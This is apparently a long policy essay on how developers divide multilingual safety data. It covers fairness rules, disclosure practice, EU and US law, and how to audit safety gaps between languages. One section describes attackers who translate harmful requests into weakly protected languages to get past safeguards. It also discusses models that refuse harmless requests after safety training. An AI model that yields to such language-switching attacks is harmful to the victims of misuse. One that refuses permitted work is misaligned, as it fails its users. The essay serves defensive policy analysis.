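But current use may be low because the service is poor. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, a Microsoft study by Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), estimated that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Much of the difference is associated with income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for those, the study attributes 2.1 percentage points to language, about a fifth of the low-resource countries' actual use. That estimate is very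 uncertain, and two of the four methods used gave ranges that just include zero. The study also classifies whole countries by one language, so Nigeria counts as high-resource. It supports the suspicion that poor service reduces use, but doesn't establish by how much.

If poor service does drive people away, training on current use can make the problem worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a system whose developer keeps retraining it on data from the remaining users. In one simulation, two groups started at equal size, the model was similarly accurate for both, and people left in proportion to the errors they met. Small chance differences grew until, after 500 rounds, almost no data came from one of the groups.

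The average can improve while the model gets worse for a shrinking group. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can rise because the shrinking group counts for less. Suppose half of B's users leave and the developer again divides the 10,000 examples in proportion to use. B now gets about 526 examples, and its unsafe-answer rate rises from 10.0% to 13.1%. The average over the remaining users falls from 2.8% to 2.5%, so a developer that tracked only the average would think the model had improved.

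People probably leave because a model is unhelpful, and few would leave because it answers harmful requests too readily. The loop is therefore more plausible for needless refusals and bad advice than for unsafe answers. But if the developer divides its safety data by traffic, B loses safety examples no matter why its users left.

One remedy is to count everyone who speaks a language instead of only those who use the model. Another is to count languages. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put the choice between people and languages on a single scale. If s_l is the number of speakers of language l, its weight in the average is

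s_l^τ / Σ s_k^τ

where the sum runs over all languages k. At τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, and at τ = 0 every language does. On the results available in 2021, the first setting gave priority to languages such as Mandarin and Hindi. Intermediate settings favoured languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor technology, and settings near zero favoured very small ones such as North Sami.

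If speakers of A and B are in the same 90:10 ratio as users, τ = 1 gives the division in the table with the lowest average, and τ = 0 gives equal shares. At τ = ½, A gets about 6,600 examples and B about 3,400, and their rates are 2.6% and 4.5%.

Someone who defends equal shares might argue that a language community deserves a decent model whatever its size, and that small communities are the least able to build their own. But equal shares raise the unsafe-answer rate for speakers of A from 2.0% to 3.3%, and in effect count each speaker of B as nine speakers of A. They also don't guarantee equal results, as Shen and colleagues found with Llama 2. Equality alone is a poor goal. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) uses a measure of inequality that is zero when a model performs equally well in every language, so a model that was equally bad in all of them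 would get a perfect score.

### Helping the worst-served group

In the example, equal shares also produce the lowest possible rate for the worst-served group, but only because both languages follow the same curve. If B's curve started at 40% instead of 20%, equal shares would give rates of 3.3% in A and 6.7% in B. The developer would minimize the higher rate by using 3,000 examples in A and 7,000 in B, which would give a rate of 5.0% in both.

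Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) pursues this goal during training. It replaces the weighted sum of group losses with the largest one:

minimise max_g L_g

This is equivalent to letting an opponent choose the weights w_g to maximize the weighted sum. In practice, the training program tracks each group's loss and shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss.

Hashimoto and colleagues connect this goal to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off. Rawls thought such an arrangement would be stable because minorities would have reason to support it. In the simulation, continued use of the system stands in for support. Hashimoto and colleagues' method needs no group labels. It gives extra weight to examples with high losses, and the developer only has to specify how small the smallest group might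 be. This would help groups defined by dialect or level of education, which developers often don't record, but it could also give extra weight to garbled or mislabelled examples.

Group DRO can work in reinforcement learning for language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied it to groups of mathematics problems. In the worst group, the share of problems solved on the first try rose from 33.9% with ordinary training to 37.7% with a simple version of the method, and to 39.6% with a version that corrects for noisy estimates. The simple version concentrated training on about 12 groups, while the corrected one spread it over about 24. The groups were kinds of problem, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would help groups of users.

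Reweighting is also a weak substitute for collecting data. If group B has 1,000 examples, giving each five times the weight doesn't supply the variety of 5,000 different examples. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting helped most when a group had very little data, but that it helped less than dividing the data well from the start.

A more serious objection is that the worst-served group may not be the one that data helps most. Suppose an unreliable judge model keeps B's measured rate above 15% whatever the developer does. A strict worst-group rule would then give nearly the whole budget to B, achieving nothing and leaving little for A.

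### A minimum standard

A limit on the unsafe-answer rate avoids some of these problems, because the developer can stop adding data to a language once it meets the limit. In the example, a 5% limit halves B's rate compared with current use and still slightly lowers the average.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies such guarantees for people who disagree about how a model should behave. In its model, guaranteeing everyone a minimum has the same effect as maximizing a weighted average that gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Likewise, the 5% limit here is equivalent to counting each speaker of B as 2.25 speakers of A. That is much closer to counting everyone equally than equal shares are, which count each speaker of B as nine speakers of A.

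The average rises faster as the limit on B's rate gets stricter. Lowering B's rate from 6.7% to 5% adds 0.08 points to the average, lowering it from 5% to 4% adds another 0.22, and lowering it from 4% to 3.3% adds another 0.36. Wojtowicz and colleagues saw the same kind of trade-off when they applied their method to the recorded preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot answers. Pooling everyone's feedback left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Setting a minimum for each person removed those losses but made people worse off on average, mainly because a few people's minimums were hard to meet.

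The developer still has to choose the limit, and the budget may be too small to meet it. Without carry-over, reaching 5% takes 3,000 examples per language, so 10,000 examples can cover three languages but not four. A developer with four languages could pay for more examples, relax the limit, or drop a language from its supported list. Dropping a language is the cheapest option, but its speakers may keep using the model.

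### Attacks through the weakest language

B's unsafe-answer rate also matters to people who don't speak B, because someone who wants help with a weapon can use a translation program to write in whichever language gets an answer. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere's research arm, lists this way around safeguards among the reasons to invest in multilingual safety.

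For such a person the average is irrelevant. If failures in A and B were independent, the chance that a harmful request succeeded in at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − u_A)(1 − u_B)

where u is the unsafe-answer rate. That is 11.8% with shares by current use, 8.7% with the lowest average and 6.6% with equal shares. The victims of the misuse could speak any language, so speakers of A have a selfish reason to pay for safety data in B.

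Meta replied to this argument in 2024. Its red team found that models could produce unsafe answers in languages with little safety data, but that the answers were often too poor to help an attacker much. This reply was reasonable at the time, and it may still hold for small models in languages such as Khmer, where Shah and colleagues found that free-form answers were often too garbled to judge.

A model's poor command of a language is a weaker defence for leading models. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page compared several Claude models' scores on a translated knowledge test with their scores in English. The weakest model reached 46% of its English score in Yoruba and 65% in Swahili, while the strongest reached 79% and 90%. The test is multiple choice, so guessing inflates these figures, and they don't measure how well the models write. But an attacker only needs instructions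 that are still usable after translation into English. A model can also be vulnerable in a major language that it writes well enough to be useful. One attack on Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always worked in Chinese but rarely in English.

The argument has limits as a case for fairness. It applies to requests where the attacker chooses the language, and much less to a teenager who asks about self-harm in the only language she speaks. It also covers every language the model understands, including unsupported ones that a minimum standard would leave out. A developer could close the gap by making the model refuse almost everything in B, but people who need a useful model in B would then not have one.

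### When more safety data doesn't help

This happened to some extent in Swahili when MSafeTemp trained Olmo, which then gave fewer unsafe answers but refused far more harmless requests. Any of the rules above could lead to the same result if the developer applied it only to unsafe answers. A developer would do better to limit both errors in each language and divide the budget between harmful and harmless prompts as well as among languages. Meta did something similar for Llama 3, adding both kinds of prompt in stages while tracking both error rates. It also found that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one, so a good division for one model may be wrong for another.

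A budget counted in examples also ignores what each example costs. Peppin and colleagues describe paying native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, and say that relying only on human annotators is often too expensive. Translation is cheaper, but a translated prompt can lose its harmful meaning. Suppose a good example in B costs four times as much as one in A. With a budget that would buy 10,000 examples in A, the lowest-average rule still spends a fifth of the money on B, but this buys only 500 examples and leaves B's rate at 13.3%. Equalizing the two rates would take 80% of the money and put both at 6.7%, double the lowest possible average of 3.3%. The two rules' results therefore differ most when the smaller language is also the more expensive one, as it often is.

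The budget would go further if native speakers spent their time on the prompts that translation handles worst, such as those about local groups, slang or laws. But speakers of different languages may disagree about what a safe answer is. A joke about religion can be harmless in one country and dangerous to its author in another. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people who compared chatbot answers often wanted opposite things, while people who judged kidney allocation agreed more about what mattered and differed mainly in how much weight they gave it. When people want opposite things, adding more examples from one group to the shared training data can make the model worse for another.

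Peppin and colleagues report that training models on local harms also made them better at avoiding global ones. A developer could apply the same limits everywhere to requests about weapons or child abuse and ask local speakers to judge other requests. It would then have to decide whose judgement counts for a language like Arabic, which is spoken in many countries with different laws.

### Policy or technical default?

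Calling a data mixture a policy choice implies that someone decided on it, could have chosen differently, and could roughly foresee who would gain or lose.

Predicting the best shares is harder than the worked example suggests, because real developers don't start with a known curve. Rolf and colleagues estimated one from a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews in two genres and used it to choose shares for larger datasets. On average, these shares gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than equal or proportional shares did, without raising the overall error. But for the largest dataset, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews happened to be in the pilot. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) found that no single factor explained carry-over in experiments on models with up to 35 billion parameters, because the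 effect depended on the combination of training settings.

A developer may therefore not know in advance how well a model trained on a given mixture will behave for Hausa speakers, but it can test the model in Hausa before release. If it finds that the model behaves much worse in Hausa than in other languages and keeps the same mixture for the next model, it is accepting that gap.

Developers often have alternatives too. The Apertus 1.5 and Olmo 3 teams, for instance, could draw on the same public data but gave multilingual examples very different shares. In the worked example without carry-over, setting shares by current use isn't even best for the average user. But if carry-over is strong, the alternatives lead to nearly the same result, so choosing between them hardly counts as a policy. If a model barely understands a language after pretraining, the developer may have no post-training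 mixture that would serve its speakers well.

It is not clear that anyone decides each group's share of the data. The shares result from many small steps, which different people may take for unrelated reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that pooling feedback still amounts to a rule for settling disagreements. Their proof assumes that people's preferences have a simple linear form and that the training requests match those in actual use. Under those assumptions, training on pooled feedback has the same average effect as picking a labeller at random for each request and following that person's choice. The number of labellers from each group then works like a number of votes. Even if the assumptions hold, the proof doesn't show that anyone chose this voting rule, because a team can follow it without having thought about it.

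Leaving the data mixture alone is therefore easier to call a policy for some developers than for others. A company that advertises its model in Thai, has seen the Thai test results and can afford more Thai data is making a policy choice when it leaves the mixture alone. A small team that fine-tunes a model on a public English dataset and never checks how it behaves in Thai is using a default that someone else chose. Better information might be enough to change what the small team does, but the company already has that information and would need a reason to spend the money.

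## What developers disclose and what the law requires

People can object to a data mixture only if the developer tells them what is in it. Most developers disclose little about their post-training data, and the main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't require them to disclose which languages it covers and in what proportions.

### Ten questions about six model families

Chalkidis read the public documents, up to August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and looked for answers to ten questions. Three are about goals: what the model should aim for, who decided that, and which goal takes priority when two conflict. Two are about people: how the developer designed the rating work, and how it hired and prepared the raters. The other five are about data: how the developer selected prompts, whether it filtered the ratings,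 how many it collected, how it used them in training, and whether it published them.

The documents mostly explain how developers use the data in fine-tuning, largely by describing a training method. They give much less detail about how developers select and filter the data. For Gemini 1.5, Google wrote that it aimed to cover use cases and its safety policies. Alibaba gave more detail for Qwen 2, saying it picked prompts for variety, richness of meaning, complexity and completeness, but none of these criteria refers to a language or a type of user. Chalkidis found nothing from OpenAI about how it chose prompts for GPT-4 or later models. The documents for Gemma don't explain how the data was used or selected, and they also leave out who chose the goals, who the raters were and how much data they produced.

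Chalkidis also graded each answer from 0 to 4. Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama earned high grades. In the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4, the companies don't explain whether or how they used human ratings.

Commercial secrecy is one possible reason. Chalkidis thinks others matter more: companies now write mainly about reasoning and agents, may have little new to report about human feedback, and increasingly use ratings and answers from models. Using models this way leaves less to report about raters, but not about prompts, because someone still decides which prompts to include in the training data.

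The survey covers public documents, so a company with a low grade may have done careful work without describing it. The survey also leaves out Olmo, one of the most open projects. None of the ten questions covers languages or dialects, so a developer could answer all of them fully without disclosing whether its safety data included any Thai. In 2023, Anthropic reported adding "some non-English human feedback data" for Claude 2, but didn't give an amount or list the languages.

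### Disclosure since the survey

The broadest comparison of companies is a yearly index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Much of that fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers kept only nine indicators the same and made several others stricter. But some companies also withdrew information they had once published.

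The scores for individual subjects are more useful here than the total. The table shows the percentage of available points that seven of the 13 companies earned on three subjects, and the average for all 13.

| Company | How it obtained its data | What the data contains | Measures against risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Writer | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Google | 33 | 0 | 40 |
| Meta | 33 | 20 | 0 |
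| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 80 |
| Alibaba | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 37 |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored as well as IBM on describing their measures against risks, but zero on disclosing what their data contains. They explain what they want their models to avoid, but not whose prompts they used to teach the models to avoid it.

Companies meet one of the five indicators about the data's contents by disclosing the share of each language. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each got their only point on these five indicators for disclosing the size of their data, and eight others got none, so only IBM and Writer could have met the language indicator.

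#### What full marks look like

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows the most that developers currently disclose. IBM estimates that, excluding code, 80% of its documents are in English, 2.3% in French and 0.19% in Arabic. Another 6.9% are in languages that its software couldn't identify, which is more than French, Spanish and German combined. IBM also lists its filters, including one that keeps only twelve languages. Hindi isn't one of them, so a Hindi speaker can see that IBM meant to remove it.

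Even so, these figures leave out most of what matters for post-training. They describe the documents before IBM decided how often to sample each source, so they aren't the proportions used in training. They also combine all training stages. If post-training supplied 1% of the documents, all in English, the total English share would be 80.2% instead of 80%, and nobody could tell from that figure that post-training had left out eleven languages. IBM says it used other models to generate training examples for harmlessness, among other purposes, but gives no language shares for those examples.

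The index only requires developers to disclose languages that make up at least 1% of the data, so IBM could have omitted Arabic and Korean and still earned the point.

#### System cards in 2026

System cards, the long documents that companies publish with new models, contain far more about test results than about data. The September 2026 card from Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It mentions removing duplicates and filtering with classifiers. According to the card, paid workers compare answers, assess safety and attack the model, but it doesn't mention where they live or which languages they speak. Anthropic (2026) gives similar descriptions of three newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes the cards.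 None of these descriptions names a language or gives the share of any type of data.

The next table compares what three companies published about languages for models from different years.

| | InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages supported | No list | Eight | "Multilingual", with no list in the card's account of training |
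| Languages in the main safety tests | English | Eight | Seven |
| Unsafe answers and over-refusals for each language | No | Yes, in a chart | No, one combined figure for each |
| Post-training shares | About 96% English | 3.0% of fine-tuning examples multilingual | None |

Three models are too few to establish a trend for the industry, but they are consistent with Chalkidis's finding that newer documents focus on results. OpenAI tested the fewest languages and disclosed the most about its prompts.

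Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless single messages sent through the API with no added instructions, so its over-refusal rate was zero in every language. But it answered 5.3% of the harmful ones unsafely across all seven languages combined. If each language had an equal share of the prompts and all the unsafe answers were in one language, the rate in that language could be up to 37%. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Anthropic grades strictly, so many of the failures were answers that tried to reduce the harm from drug use but included too much detail. With the instructions used on Claude.ai, the combined rate of unsafe answers was 0.47%, and the same worst case would be about 3.3%.

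Anthropic ran the tests and has the results for each language. Publishing them would add one small table to a document of more than 200 pages. It has already published scores by language on a translated knowledge test, so commercial secrecy is a weak explanation for combining the safety results.

Releasing a model's parameters doesn't reveal what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The report also praises a Swiss consortium for releasing its model's data, so full disclosure is possible, but the best-known open models don't provide it.

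### What the law requires

Lawmakers wrote most rules on training data to address copyright, and most rules on advanced models to prevent catastrophes. Neither aim covers models that serve some groups of users worse than others.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering the choice of post-training data. Article 53 and Annex XI require the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it obtained and selected its data, the data's scope and main characteristics, how it cleaned and filtered the data, and any methods it used to detect biases. For the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk, the documentation must also describe alignment and fine-tuning. The developer must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, but the public has no right to see it. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version.

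The code of practice that the European Commission endorsed in 2025 includes a form for meeting this duty. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. On the form, developers give a general description of the data's scope, with language as one of the suggested characteristics. A developer could write "mainly English, with more than 40 other languages" without giving each language's share. A regulator could probably argue that these shares are among the data's main characteristics, but the Act doesn't mention them.

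The Act also requires a public summary of the training content. The Commission's template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, as well as the languages in the data. But like IBM's figures, the summary describes the data as a whole, and pretraining data makes up so much of the total that the summary can't show which languages the safety data covered.

A stricter rule applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Article 10 requires their data to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the geographical and behavioural setting where people will use the system. The article doesn't apply to a general chatbot merely because many people use it. If a similar rule applied to chatbots, a company that advertised its model in Thai would have to consider whether its data suited Thai speakers.

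California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used, including their sources, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers post-training data. It does not require developers to disclose which languages or dialects the data contains, or anything about the people who wrote the prompts.

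SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release one, listing, among other things, the languages it supports. The law doesn't define support or require any test of it. Large developers must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in one incident. Bad advice to a Hausa-speaking farmer is far below that threshold, but a weapons recipe that the model refuses to give in English and provides in Hausa could be above it. The law therefore gives developers a reason to test their models in less common languages, but mainly to stop attackers from exploiting those languages.

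New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Audits could uncover problems that companies don't disclose, but an auditor mainly checks a company against the law and the company's own commitments. If neither mentions languages, the auditor has little reason to ask about them.

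None of these laws requires a developer to publish the share of its post-training data in each language, to separate safety data from the rest, or to report unsafe answers and over-refusals by language. A company can comply with all of them and leave its users unable to tell whether it trained the model to behave safely in their language.

### A one-page mixture record

A developer could supply the missing information in a table with one row for each supported language and one for all other languages combined. The example below shows the Swahili row with invented figures, laid out vertically to make it easier to read.

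| Field | Entry for Swahili |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness data | 5,200 of 2,000,000 examples (0.26%); 0.2% of training weight |
| Safety data | 300 of 100,000 examples (0.3%): 200 harmful prompts, 100 harmless |
| Tasks | Chat 97%, long documents 3%, tool use none |
| Sources | Public datasets 80%, contractors 15%, user logs 5% |
| Origin of helpfulness data | Written by people 20%, translated 70%, synthetic 10% |
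| Origin of safety data | All translated from English |
| Filters | Kept 52% of 10,000 helpfulness examples (English: 78%); the quality score removed most of the rest |
| Tested | 500 harmful prompts, 8% answered unsafely; 500 harmless prompts, 5% refused |
| Known gaps | No safety prompts about local groups or laws; no text that mixes Swahili and English; no tests with tools |
| Approved by | Head of post-training, May 2026; review before the next release |

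The row includes several details that a single figure for Swahili's share of the data would hide. Swahili makes up about the same small share of the safety data as of the helpfulness data, but no Swahili speaker wrote any of the safety prompts. A shop owner who wants an agent that works in Swahili can see that the developer neither trained nor tested the model for that. The developer may also have an inexpensive way to improve the model. If the filters had kept Swahili examples at the same rate as English ones, the developer would have had 7,800 of them instead of 5,200 without buying more. The discarded examples may have been poor, but a difference that large is worth checking.

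The record should give training weights as well as counts. For reinforcement learning, it should count only the prompts that produced a training signal.

The last field may matter most for deciding whether a mixture is a policy. Chalkidis found that half of the model families had no explicit statement of who chose even the general goals. Someone who has to sign the record has at least seen the totals, so the developer can't easily call the same gaps in the next version an oversight.

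*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, borrowed a practice from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet describing its properties and proper use. It proposed that dataset creators answer questions about why they created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman published *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. A data statement describes the variety of language, the speakers and the annotators. It would list Nigerian English and American English separately instead of labelling both "English". *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, added test results broken down by group.

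A datasheet or data statement describes one dataset. Post-training may draw on dozens, and even good documentation for each doesn't show how much weight each one had in training. The mixture record would supply that information, and could link to the datasheets and data statements for detail.

### Objections and remedies

The most common objection to disclosure is that the mixture is a trade secret. Laboratories spend a lot on finding good mixtures, and a competitor could copy the result for free. xAI argued trade secrecy when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as another reason for companies to withhold information about data, but note that such pressures can't explain why IBM scored full marks while others scored zero. IBM doesn't compete at the front of the field, so its openness doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google would lose nothing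 by disclosing.

The objection is stronger for some parts of the record than for others. A detailed breakdown of coding and mathematics data could help a rival build a better model, but the share of safety prompts written in Swahili probably couldn't. That figure would also be of little use in a copyright case because it doesn't identify any book or website.

Developers could protect most of the remaining confidential information by reporting each share as a range: under 0.01%, 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% or over 10%. Rivals would learn little, but users could still distinguish Apertus 1.5, with about 26% multilingual fine-tuning examples, from Olmo 3, with under 5%. AB 2013 already allows developers to give the size of their datasets in general ranges.

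Delaying publication of the record is a worse remedy. Anthropic released at least four models in September and October 2026, so a record published six months after launch could describe a model that many users had already stopped using. It would still help researchers who study how data mixtures affect behaviour.

A public list of gaps in safety data would save attackers little time. It could show them that a model has no safety data in Zulu, for example, but anyone with a translation program can try 50 languages in an afternoon. Companies have argued against disclosure on security grounds before and then found a level of detail they could accept. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

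The risk is more serious when the developer has found a severe weakness that isn't yet public. The developer could then fix the problem first and publish the details after a fixed period, as software companies do with security flaws. The period has to be short, because speakers of the affected language need a warning. During that period, the developer could stop listing the language as supported.

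Disclosure poses the greatest privacy risk for languages with few speakers. If only three people wrote to a chatbot in Romansh, a count of their conversations could reveal something about them, and a description of the five contractors who wrote the safety prompts might identify them to their neighbours. Developers can avoid this by combining small groups and rounding the counts. Dialect is harder to report safely, because to count the prompts from speakers of African American English, a developer would have to guess something close to a user's race from their writing. It would be safer to report only the dialect data deliberately collected with the writers' consent, and to label the rest as unknown.

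The first half of the record should cost developers little, because they already know which datasets they used, and free software can identify most major languages, as IBM's answers show. Testing each language costs much more, especially if native speakers check the results. A small team that fine-tunes a public model could copy most of its record from its data suppliers and write "not tested" where that is true. One company that declined to take part in the transparency index said its staff were too busy. Another said such disclosure doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the index's three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

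A better objection is that the shares could mislead people. Safety training carries over well between some languages, so a model with no Galician data may still be safe in Galician, while a large share of Igbo data may not make the model safer in Igbo if the translations are bad. If journalists ranked companies by these shares, a developer could move up by adding thousands of cheap machine-translated prompts. The record therefore needs to show where the data came from and how the model performed. Without test results, readers can use the shares to decide where to look for problems, but not to confirm them.

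Giving auditors confidential access could settle some of these disputes. IBM gave an outside firm, Schellman, access to its training data as part of an audit against an international standard for managing AI. An auditor could confirm that a published range is correct without revealing the exact figure. SB 53 includes a similar compromise for the documents it requires. A company may black out trade secrets, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years.

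Audits can't replace publication, though. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies and lawmakers increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that this can't create the trust that public information does. A clinic in Mombasa choosing a model for its patients also can't read a confidential audit. If the safety prompts were all translated from English and nobody tested the model with tools in Swahili, the clinic needs to know before it signs a contract.

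## How to test whether groups of users are treated alike

The clinic in Mombasa could commission an audit instead of relying on what the developer publishes. The audit would compare how the model treats patients who write in Swahili and those who write in English, which requires no access to the training data. It can measure a gap between the groups fairly well, but explaining the gap usually takes experiments that only the developer can run.

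### Setting up the comparison

The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results, because someone who looks through enough groups afterwards will find one that the model seems to treat badly. The clinic's list might include English, Swahili and the mixture of the two that many patients write. A broader audit could start with the languages the developer lists as supported and add a few others, since people use those too.

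Next, the auditor writes matched prompts. Every group gets the same requests, and every harmful request is paired with a harmless one in nearly the same words. To compare dialects, the auditor has speakers of each dialect phrase the requests in their own way. To test stated identity, the auditor changes a single word in the user's introduction. *How I Aligned Your Model* separates harmless requests that a model can safely answer in full from those where a good answer leaves out some details, and measures over-refusal only on the first kind. The clinic would also need ordinary medical questions with known answers, because a test of refusals doesn't detect bad advice.

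Native speakers then check whether each prompt sounds natural, and whether people where they live would consider it harmful or harmless. If a prompt fails this check in one language, the auditor drops it in every language so that the sets still match. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asia, 32 native speakers each reviewed 100 machine-generated examples. They rated 79.5% as high quality and 8.2% as poor in both writing and labelling. An 8% flaw rate may be tolerable in training data, but in a test it could hide or create a gap of several points.

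The auditor should test the model as patients would use it, with the same app, instructions and filters. The model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor should run each prompt more than once. Zhang and colleagues compared commercial models on harmful requests in ten languages, running each prompt ten times, and found that answers varied more in low-resource languages.

Finally, graders label each response as unsafe, a needless refusal, garbled or acceptable. The auditor compares the rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals across groups and gives an uncertainty range for each gap. The test should detect gaps in both directions. Of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 were least safe in English, although 16 of those were variants of xAI's Grok.

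### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose the model really answers 2% of harmful requests unsafely in English and 5% in Swahili. To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each group needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. The usual value of z₁ is 1.96, which means a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. With z₂ = 0.84, the test has 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The formula then gives

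(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.03² ≈ 585

and a slightly more exact version gives 590. With that many prompts, the auditor would expect about 12 unsafe answers in English and 30 in Swahili, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.9 to 5.1 points. With 100 prompts per language it would run from about −2 to 8, so the auditor couldn't rule out that Swahili was the safer language.

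An audit that compares 40 languages with English at the 5% level will find about two "significant" gaps by chance, even if the model treats all the languages alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the auditor tests each language at the 0.125% level. This roughly doubles the number of prompts needed to detect a gap of the same size.

| True rates | Prompts per group, one comparison | Prompts per group, 40 comparisons |
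|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 140 | 290 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 920 |
| 2% and 5% | 590 | 1,240 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 8,100 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the languages the auditor flags, instead of the chance of any false alarm. That suits a first search for problems, if the auditor then retests the flagged languages with new prompts.

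These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and variations on one request aren't. MSafeTemp makes up to 15 versions of each request in each language. If the results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.3, then 15 versions are worth only

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.3) ≈ 2.9

independent prompts. Matching the requests across languages helps in the other direction, because requests that fail in English are more likely to fail in Swahili too. The auditor can then use McNemar's test, which looks only at the requests where the two languages gave different results.

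A small test will miss most gaps, so failing to find one doesn't show that the model treats the groups alike. To claim equal treatment, the auditor has to choose a margin and show that the whole plausible range of the gap lies within it. If both groups have a true rate of 2% and the margin is one percentage point, the test needs about 3,400 prompts per group for 80% power.

### The government institutes' joint test

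A network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union has worked on testing methods since 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice guidance in July. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's joint multilingual test, which shows that an audit is hard even with native speakers and public money.

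Singapore led the test, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Their institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts by hand or by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. An automated judge graded the answers, and each institute also had people grade the answers in the languages it was responsible for.

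Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable on average. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. On privacy, English scored lower than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

With 699 prompts per language and about 15% of answers unacceptable, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more, or about 17 points within a category of 100 prompts. The 8-point privacy gap could well be due to chance, particularly since it compares English with whichever language did best. The reported results also come from a single run per language, although the institutes had checked that repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results. Both models are now old, so the exercise's methods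 are more useful than its rates.

The automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, the disagreement was 5% or less. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than any language's gap from English, so an audit that relied on the judge alone could have got the size or even the direction of the gap wrong.

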